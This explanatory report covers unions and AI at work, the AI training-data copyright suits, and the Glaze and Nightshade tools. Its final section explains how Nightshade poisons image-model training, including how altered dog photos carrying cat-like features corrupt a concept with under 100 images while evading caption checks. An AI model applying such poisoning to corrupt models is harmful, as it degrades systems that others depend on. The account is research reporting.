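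They found that front-line staff were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them. The agreement therefore benefits Kaiser by making employees more willing to use its tools. Whether employees benefit as much depends on whether they can use their say to reject tools as well as improve them.

### Jobs that disappear without layoffs

Clerical workers at Yale University describe a kind of job loss that is harder to fight, in which Yale leaves a post empty when someone retires or quits and expects the remaining staff to manage with AI. UNITE HERE Local 34, which represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers there, called this "passive automation" in an October 2026 report. Yale had committed $150 million over five years to AI in 2024, and late that year it launched Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several chatbots.

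*Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes the report and a rally where one member said she now did the work of three people. Tamera Sternberger, a program coordinator, used to spend at least half her time writing and editing appeals to donors. Her managers now generate most of that text with Clarity, and she moves equipment and sets up rooms.

Yale says using AI is voluntary. The union points to mandatory training, pressure from managers and job advertisements that ask for fluency in AI. It has filed a grievance alleging that Yale never gave 90 days' notice, which a 2022 agreement requires for technology that could substantially alter members' work.

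The union's membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and then fell sharply. The drop fits the union's account but is weak evidence for it, because Yale also paused hiring that summer when it faced a higher federal tax on its endowment. Comparing offices that use Clarity heavily with similar offices that don't would be a better test. Sternberger's account is more direct evidence that AI has changed a job, but it covers only one job.

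Passive automation also avoids the usual protections, such as contract restrictions on layoffs, since the employer never lays anyone off. Minimum staffing levels would help because they require the employer to refill vacant posts regardless of what software it buys.

### When an employer must bargain

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a private US employer with unionized staff must bargain with the union over wages, hours and working conditions. Whether that includes a decision to automate is unsettled. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision itself. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning firm ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court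 required bargaining only over the effects of that decision, such as severance pay, and expressly left open whether employers must bargain over decisions to automate.

Suppose a newspaper buys software to replace its copy editors. The union would cite *Fibreboard*, since the paper still needs the same editing and is only getting it more cheaply. The paper would cite *First National Maintenance* and answer that choosing its technology is a decision about how to run the business. If the paper is right, it can choose the software without bargaining but must negotiate over severance, retraining and timing. Even if the union is right, the paper can impose its final offer once the two sides have bargained in good faith and reached a deadlock. A notice clause like Politico's at least lets the union avoid arguing over which case applies.

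A union can also agree to waive its right to bargain over later changes. Aronow says the Times put such a waiver in its AI proposal and would not admit that it was one.

Employers must also give a union information it needs to bargain or to enforce its contract. In May 2026 the union representing the Times' technology staff filed a charge with the labour board, alleging that the company had refused three requests for information about its use of AI. It also filed grievances over AI that monitors employees' performance, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). A Times spokesperson accused the Guild of deliberately delaying contract negotiations, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. On monitoring, the union could cite as precedent the labour board's 1997 ruling that employers must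 bargain before installing hidden cameras, and argue that software which analyses an engineer's output is similar.

The Act also protects employees who have no union, provided they act together over their working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. If five claims clerks walk out because AI is scoring their work unfairly, their employer generally can't fire them for it. It can usually fire a clerk who refuses alone, unless she is acting for her colleagues or relying on a right in a union contract. The five will probably lose their protection if they stay at their desks on full pay and refuse only the tasks that involve AI, and the Act doesn't protect sabotage at all.

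An employer can also permanently replace people who strike for better terms, but not people who strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning a breach of the Act. The Kaiser therapists' union called its walkout an unfair labour practice strike. That status would have protected the therapists' jobs if the labour board agreed.

In German workplaces with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council, which is separate from any union and cannot call a strike. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and German courts read this broadly enough to cover much ordinary office software. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision, so a German employer, unlike an American one, cannot impose its terms after a deadlock. Since 2021 the council has also had the right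 to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess AI.

However, this right depends on monitoring, not on AI as such. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT without the works council's agreement. The staff used private accounts in a web browser, so the company could not see what they did. A works council can also obtain compensation for people who lose their jobs in a major restructuring, but it cannot veto the job cuts.

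### Engineers who object to the customer

US law gives less protection to employees who object to how a customer will use their work. The National Labor Relations Act protects people who act together in their interests as employees, and refusing to build a military system may not qualify.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to announce that it would not renew the contract and to publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

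Google responded differently in April 2024, when employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California. They wanted the company to drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. In February 2025 it also removed the pledge about weapons from its principles.

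The tactics differed, and occupying an office is easier to punish than signing a letter, but bargaining power had probably shifted too. Large technology companies had laid off many people since 2018, so resignation was a weaker threat, and government cloud contracts had become more valuable. A company can also drop a promise by changing its principles, whereas a union could enforce a contract. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes technology workers forming and joining unions, although US law does not require employers to bargain over which customers they serve.

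### How many people quietly refuse

The best-known figure on workplace sabotage comes from Writer, a San Francisco company that sells generative AI to businesses. In December 2024, it commissioned the research firm Workplace Intelligence to survey 800 executives and 800 other employees in the United States. Of the employees, 31% admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, as did 41% of the younger ones.

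Many headlines repeated the word "sabotage", but the survey used it for behaviour ranging from tampering with performance figures to make AI look bad to refusing to use a tool or take a training course. Someone who tried a chatbot, found that it invented figures and went back to a spreadsheet could count as a saboteur. The 31% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on deliberate resistance among these employees than as an estimate. Writer also has a commercial interest in the finding, since employers who believe that staff are rejecting their AI tools may want to buy better ones.

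Surveys by researchers with no product to sell suggest more ordinary reasons for not using AI. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 employed Americans about AI at work. Among those who rarely or never used chatbots in their jobs, the most common major reason, given by 36%, was that they had no use for them there. About a fifth said they weren't interested, which could mean either principled objection or indifference. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI was likely to affect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they report that 83% used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where employers didn't. Employers may encourage AI mainly where it is useful, so encouragement may not explain the whole gap. Still, if most people who don't use AI were determined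 to resist it, encouragement should make less difference.

All three surveys are from 2025 or earlier, and AI tools have improved and spread a great deal since then. As fewer people find the tools useless for their jobs, refusal may account for a larger share of non-use. A survey could measure this by asking non-users whether they would use a tool if it worked well, and asking those who say no whether they object to AI itself, to its effect on jobs, or to the way their employer introduced it.

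### A share in AI, or opposition to it

Unions disagree about how far to cooperate on AI, most sharply over data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction until federal safeguards exist. Unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support the bill, while building workers stand to gain jobs from the projects it would pause. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from their members.

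People who favour bargaining argue that employers will introduce AI anyway, so a union that refuses to discuss it leaves management to decide alone. Some also find the technology useful. Aronow's colleagues at the Times have used machine learning to trace ships evading sanctions and to identify bomb craters in Gaza, and he wants rules for such tools rather than a ban. He also thinks journalists should get a share of licensing income soon, while AI companies need good training data and before those companies grow larger.

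Opponents can answer that a share of the income would give journalists a stake in selling the material that trains their replacements. They can also object that a joint committee makes management's own decisions look like joint ones. Experience at the Times gives some support to this second objection. Aronow says colleagues in the Tech Guild, whose contract provides for such a committee, told him that it doesn't address their concerns without strict enforcement and a requirement that the union agree.

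Both sides could accept the Politico result, since the journalists there used a bargained clause to get rid of two AI products. They would still disagree about a tool that works well. A union that bargains for a share would ask who gets the savings, and might accept fewer jobs for higher pay or retraining. A share of the savings would do little for Sternberger, who has lost the writing that made up half her job.

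## Lawsuits over training data

Most AI developers have signed no union contract, but copyright law still applies to them, so a novelist can sue an AI company that copied her books even if she has never worked for it. By June 2026, claimants had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, most over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). More followed that autumn, including suits by US newspapers against Brave Software and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, 2026).

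### How a suit puts pressure on a company

A copyright owner who sues has to show that she owns the work and that the developer copied it. Copying is often easy to prove, because a developer has to store a copy of a book before training a model on it. American developers therefore tend to argue that their copying was fair use. If the court agrees, they owe nothing for the copying.

Before the court decides, each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other through discovery, which can reveal things a company would rather keep private. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent two pirate book collections, LibGen and Anna's Archive. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*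 (2026). But discovery has limits, and a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic explain their own torrenting for use against Meta, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

One author's claim is worth little compared with the cost of suing. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a judge must first certify the class by finding that the claims are similar enough to try together. Certification can expand a suit over a handful of books to cover hundreds of thousands.

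A copyright owner who sues can seek statutory damages instead of proving what she lost. US law normally sets these between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. She can seek them only if she registered the work with the U.S. Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

A lawsuit can also hurt a company long before any judgment. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a small legal research company, in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), and lost its appeal five years later. This kind of pressure works best against the companies with the least money, since a company like Meta can afford years of legal bills.

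### Two fair use rulings in one week

Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original
- the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts
- how much the defendant copied, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose required
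- the effect on the market for the original

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued over the training of Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's different uses of books. He held that training was fair use, because the model learned from the books to write new text and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their work. He compared their fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more books. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

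But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and its plan to train on some of them did not excuse taking them all.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company but disagreed with Alsup about competition. Chhabria thought the enormous number of romance novels or magazine articles a model can produce might reduce sales of human-written books, even if none of them copied those books. He thought this harm, known as market dilution, could make training unlawful in many cases. The plaintiffs lost because they offered no evidence of it. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative and said the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm. His ruling covers only the thirteen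 authors who sued, because he had not certified a class.

The rest of *Kadrey* concerns BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users upload pieces of a file to one another while they download it. The authors say Meta distributed pirated books this way. According to Van der Sar, Meta replies that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. In 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his ruling on training, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

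The table compares these rulings with the 2026 appeal decision in the Ross case.

| Factor | Bartz: training | Bartz: pirated library | Kadrey: training | Ross: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Meta | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors | Slightly favours Ross |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Meta | Favours Thomson Reuters |
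| Market effect | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Meta, for lack of evidence | Favours Thomson Reuters |

### The $1.5 billion settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025 he certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in it, and the next month the company agreed to settle. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

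Split among 482,000 books, $1.5 billion is about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees and costs. Payment is per book, so a novelist with six eligible titles has six claims. Authors often have to share each payment with their publisher, and the default for most trade books is an equal split.

Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the statutory minimum of $750 a book, about $14.5 billion at $30,000 a book, and about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. It settled for roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. If it believed a maximum award had even a one in forty chance, settling cost less than the expected loss from that outcome alone. The copyright owners also had reasons to settle, since a jury could have chosen a figure near the minimum and an appeal could have taken years.

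Some class members objected that Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was too small or that the lawyers were getting too much. The judge rejected both objections, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case.

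Anthropic paid this money for how it got the books, not for training on them, which Alsup had already found lawful. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not any model, and gives it no licence for the future. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning, so the part of his ruling that favours AI companies stands, though other judges do not have to follow it.

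### The Ross appeal

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judgments. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". It based many of the questions on headnotes.

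Ross argued that its customers never saw Westlaw's headnotes, because its software was only trained on them and then returned text from court opinions, which nobody owns. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find law, and Ross used them to build a product for the same purpose. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

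Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, follows the court's reasoning through each fair use factor. Ross pointed out that it had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes. The court answered that Ross did not need the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from about ten million free judgments. Using the headnotes was only quicker, and "ease is not a justification for copying".

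Rights holders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to knowledge, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), published before the ruling, lists the differences from the larger cases: Ross's software generated nothing new, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly.

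Those differences make the decision a poor guide to whether a chatbot may be trained on novels. It is more threatening to a company that trains on a newspaper to answer questions about the news, because that product could replace the newspaper. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but the main suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are in New York and California.

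### The New York Times case and the argument for fair use

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming billions of dollars in damages (Fortune, 2023). A Manhattan court now handles that case together with more than a dozen others, including one by the Authors Guild. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He had not yet ruled in November 2026, when he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs* (Albanese, 2026) counted 52 briefs by the October deadline, of which 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported the companies and eight were neutral. The US Justice Department also urged Stein to find that training is fair use.

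The companies argue that copyright protects an author's sentences, but not the facts in them, her style, or the patterns of English that they share with millions of other sentences. They say training requires a copy of the text, but its purpose is to extract those patterns. Nobody reads the copy, and the model does not ordinarily reproduce it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association therefore calls training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

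Precedent supports this argument. In 2015 the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Stein allowed Google to scan millions of whole books, without permission, to build a search tool that showed only snippets. Other appeals courts have allowed a company to store students' essays to detect plagiarism and a games developer to copy a rival's software to learn how to make compatible games. In each case the defendant copied entire works as a step towards something else. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), an analysis on the law professor Matthew Sag's website, criticizes the trial judge in the Ross case for barely explaining why such precedents did not apply.

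The companies also argue that competition from a model's non-infringing output isn't the kind of market harm copyright prevents. Copyright has never stopped anyone from reading a hundred novels and writing a competing one, so if a model produces a new detective story that copies nobody's expression, any sales it takes come from lawful competition. They say it is circular to count lost licence fees as harm, because an owner can claim to have lost a fee only if the law already requires one. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as a form of harm for this reason. The trial judge in the Ross case disagreed and held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm.

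A rule requiring permission might also leave AI development to the richest companies. Web-scale datasets contain work by millions of people, many of them impossible to find, and only a few developers could pay to license most of it. University researchers and small competitors would have to do without. Groups outside the AI industry, including library associations and the American Council of the Blind, have also filed in support of fair use.

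The plaintiffs answer that copying at this scale is unlike one person's reading, and that licensing is already practical. A brief from the Association of American Publishers and its allies, quoted by Albanese, argues that broad fair use replaces "negotiated exchange with uncompensated use". Chhabria's dilution theory is probably the plaintiffs' best argument, but it requires evidence. Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI argued that the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict of interest. The author denies having a conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike the study.

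The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, Rijo reports. This distinction between training and use fits the precedents well. A reader who gets the substance of today's article from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper, whereas using last year's article as one of billions of training documents doesn't replace a visit.

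The potential damages depend partly on what counts as one work. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At the $750 minimum, these would total $8.1 billion. But US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work in calculating statutory damages. If the court counted each newspaper issue as one work, and each issue had 150 articles, the 10.8 million articles would become 72,000 works and the minimum would fall to $54 million.

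### Tracing an image to an artist

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought one of the first of these cases, suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over image generators. Their suit alleges mass infringement through training on copyrighted work without consent (*When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025). Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it that October but let the artists amend it. In August 2024 he allowed their main copyright claims to proceed, including the theory that the model itself contains compressed copies of their work. That ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to infringement, and did not decide fair use. The trial schedule later moved into 2027.

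It is hard for artists to show that a generated picture came from their work. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this problem in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They trained an image model on public-domain art by 744 artists and generated a picture. For each artist, they then worked out what the model would have produced without that artist's work in its training data. If the picture barely changed, they concluded that it could not be attributed to that artist.

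Retraining a large model 744 times would take too long. An earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), describes a way to avoid this by building the model from several components, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the dataset. Switching off every component trained on a particular work leaves a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that work.

*'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that attribution weakens as the dataset grows, which the scientists call attribution decay. Dai told Yavuz that, with enough data, removing any single piece of it makes no significant difference to the picture. A company could use this to argue that its pictures do not derive from any particular artist. Dai noted the irony that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing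 the output is".

The study has two weaknesses as legal evidence. First, it does not address the copying that happens before training, which is the basis of most of these suits. An artist who proves that a company stored her paintings doesn't need to trace any output to them. Second, the method removes one artist at a time. Removing any one of 744 artists may change the output very little, but that doesn't show that none of them contributed, and a class action is brought on behalf of the whole group.

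A test that removes one source from the training data can also miss indirect copying. Yavuz discusses David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, which a model might reproduce without training on the original because the data still contained parodies and photographs of it. A court would ask whether the generated picture was substantially similar to Hockney's and whether the developer had access to his work, directly or through copies. Close resemblance could be strong evidence of copying even if deleting the original file changed nothing. Because models memorize some images, a general result about large datasets cannot rule out copying in a particular case.

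The finding matters more for how to divide money. If artists received royalties in proportion to their measurable influence on each picture, most payments would be close to zero. A flat sum for each work, as in the Anthropic settlement, doesn't require measuring influence.

### Rulings in Britain and Germany

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. That November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over early versions that put its watermark on generated pictures. The judge later gave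 Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

One week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output. European law lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner objects, but the court decided this exception does not cover memorized lyrics. OpenAI could appeal.

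The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular songs, whereas the London court accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no images. But their disagreement over whether weights can be a copy has large consequences. On the London judge's view, a developer can train a model in a country with permissive rules and offer it in Britain. If the Munich court is right, offering a model that has memorized protected work may infringe copyright regardless of where it was trained.

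### What the suits have changed

The clearest change is in how developers have to obtain books. At an assumed $15 per second-hand copy, buying one of each of the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $7 million, roughly one two-hundredth of what the company paid for having pirated them. Scanning would add to the cost, but a developer that follows Alsup's ruling would still have good reason to avoid pirate sites. Authors gain little, because second-hand sales pay them no royalties.

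Lawsuits have won lasting payments where the copyright owners control a large, valuable catalogue and neither side is sure who would win. The major record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed its recordings for a new service. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made. Warner Music settled with both companies the following month. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and limit downloads, and Warner said artists could choose whether to allow their names, voices and likenesses to be used. These settlements came closer than Anthropic's to setting terms for a product, because they changed what the companies trained on and what their customers could do.

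Such licences depend on the risk that AI companies will lose in court. If Stein rules for OpenAI and the higher courts agree, publishers will find it harder to charge for training alone, though they could still sell access to articles behind a paywall or permission to reproduce them in answers. If he rules for the publishers, the price of a licence will probably rise, and companies that have already signed cheap deals will have an advantage.

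### Who is left out

The registration rule excludes many people. Anthropic downloaded millions of files, but its settlement covers only about 482,000 books, partly because some files were duplicates and partly because the class left out books whose owners had not registered them in time. Publishers often register books routinely, but few illustrators register every drawing, and hardly anyone registers blog posts. In the Andersen case, Orrick dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims in 2023 because neither artist had registered their works.

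Claims that do not require registration can also be dismissed. A 3D artist in Los Angeles sued Meta, alleging that it removed copyright information, such as a creator's name, from art used for training. A judge dismissed the proposed class action in 2026 but allowed the artist to revise the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

Creators who do not own the copyright in their work, such as most screenwriters and staff journalists, cannot sue over its use in training. If The New York Times won its lawsuit, any damages would go to the company, and its journalists would still have to bargain for a share. A translator or copy editor who loses jobs to a model may have no claim if her work was not in the training data. An illustrator has no claim when a generator imitates her style without copying a particular picture, because copyright does not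 protect style.

People who can sue may want something other than money. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein analysed a survey of 252 working artists in the United States and found 137 combinations of views on threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and pay. The most common combination accounted for only 7.1% of the artists. Some would give their work to AI companies freely, some wanted a share of revenue, and one proposed a tax on the use of AI art. A class settlement offers all of them the same payment. Members can usually opt out and sue alone, but a court cannot create the tax, and an artist who wants her pictures kept out of the next model has to find some other way to protect them.

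## How Glaze and Nightshade disrupt image training, and how well they hold up

Researchers at the University of Chicago have developed two free programs that artists can use to alter a picture before posting it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong thing. Neither program keeps the picture out of a dataset. Glaze, released in March 2023, protects an artist's style from imitation. Nightshade, which the group described that October, attacks the general-purpose models that companies train.

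Glaze responds to the imitation of artists' styles, which copyright does not protect. Anyone can type a famous artist's name into an image generator and get a picture in that artist's style. To imitate a less famous artist, someone can fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, on a few of the artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card could be enough. A Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared it.

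### How a model reads a picture

Most image generators work on a compressed version of a picture rather than on its pixels. A part of the model called the feature extractor, or encoder, turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features. Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512-pixel picture to 16,384 numbers. The model learns to remove noise from these numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

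Researchers treat each list of numbers as a point in feature space, which has one dimension for every number in the list. Pictures with similar lists are close together in feature space, and training on either one has a similar effect on the model.

A perturbation is a small change to a picture's pixels that is hard for people to see but moves the picture a long way in feature space. For example, suppose one feature were the sum of all 786,432 colour values, each multiplied by either +1 or −1, and a program changed every value by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. If it moves values up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 1,800. If it raises every value with a plus sign and lowers every value with a minus sign, the changes add up and the sum shifts by almost 1.6 million, nearly 900 times as far. Yet the two altered pictures look equally close to the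 original. Real encoders are more complicated, so the software has to find the right pattern by making small adjustments and measuring their effect hundreds of times.

Earlier programs, such as Fawkes and LowKey, used perturbations to protect photographs from face recognition. A face recognition system mainly needs features that identify a person, but an image generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record objects, positions and colours. Shifting all of them takes a much larger change to the image. Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey on artworks and found that they protected style poorly even when the changes were plainly visible.

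### Glaze

Glaze concentrates the change on style. Nobody has a formula for style, which may depend mostly on colour in an impressionist painting and on shape in a cubist one, so the Chicago team used a second model to repaint each picture in a different style.

Suppose the illustrator who drew the heron runs her drawing through Glaze. The program calculates the average position of her pictures in feature space and compares it with more than a thousand styles from art history. It randomly picks a style fairly far from hers, say Van Gogh's oil paintings. A style-transfer model then repaints the heron in thick brushstrokes without changing its pose. This version serves only as a target. Glaze searches for a small change to the original drawing that brings its features close to the target's. Because both pictures show the same heron, most of the difference between their features comes from style.

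In symbols, Glaze looks for the perturbation δ that

minimizes Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

where:

- x is the original picture and x + δ is the version the artist posts
- T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the picture repainted in that style
- Φ is the feature extractor, which turns a picture into its list of features
- Dist is the distance between two lists of features
- |δ| is how visible the change is, and p is the most visible change allowed

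Glaze measures how visible its changes are with LPIPS, a score designed to match how different two pictures look to people. The team capped this score at 0.05 for most tests. Altering one picture took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

The team calls this cloaking. A model fine-tuned on the illustrator's cloaked pictures learns to connect her name with a style between hers and Van Gogh's. Even a weak cloak can be useful. A small shift in features may not change which name a face recognition system picks, but it changes what a generator draws, and an imitator has little use for a blend of two styles.

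The team tested Glaze on work by 4 living artists and 195 historical ones. It asked other artists to compare the imitations with the originals and say whether the protection had worked. For the living artists' work on Stable Diffusion, 94.3% of the answers were yes, compared with 4.6% when the imitator had trained on unaltered pictures. The figure was 87.2% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures, and it stayed above 85% after several standard attempts to undo the cloaks. Raters could also count the protection as successful if the imitation was ugly, which is reasonable because an ugly imitation is unlikely to take work from anyone.

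A drawback of cloaking is that the artist's customers see the altered picture. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post pictures cloaked at the standard strength. About a third accepted four times that strength, at which anyone can see the changes. Artists' organizations helped recruit the respondents, so they may have been more worried about imitation than artists in general.

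The team warned from the start that later methods might defeat Glaze. It also said that Glaze helps established artists less, because imitators can use the unprotected pictures those artists posted years ago.

### Nightshade and the dog that becomes a cat

Twenty cloaked pictures will hardly affect a model trained on hundreds of millions. When the Chicago researchers used Glaze's method against general-purpose models, they needed about 800 pictures to corrupt a single concept, such as the object "dog" or the style "anime". Nightshade, a form of data poisoning, needed fewer than 100 in Stable Diffusion XL, as Shan, Ding and colleagues reported in *Nightshade* (2023).

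Someone who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" has to compete only with other pictures of dogs, so poisoning a model can take far fewer altered pictures than the millions many people had assumed. The researchers examined LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned pictures. About 0.1% of the captions, or 600,000, mentioned dogs, and more than nine in ten concepts appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions. The researchers call this concept sparsity.

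The crudest way to corrupt what a model learns about dogs is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A model that trains on enough of them draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. This took 500 to 1,000 pictures in the team's tests, but a program that checks whether captions match pictures caught about nine in ten of them.

Nightshade hides the mismatch between image and caption. It starts with an accurately captioned photograph of a dog and a typical picture of a cat. It then searches, much as Glaze does, for a small change that brings the photograph close to the cat picture in feature space. A person still sees a dog, but the model receives the word "dog" with features close to a cat's. After training on enough of these pairs, the model produces a cat running in snow when asked for "a dog running in snow".

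The altered pictures work partly because they all push the model's weights in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, and many have careless captions, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

### What Nightshade did to four models

The team attacked 121 concepts in four models. It trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. It updated the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each, as companies often do with existing models. For each poisoned concept, the team then generated 1,000 pictures and counted how many failed to show the concept. An automatic classifier judged the pictures, and 185 people rated samples.

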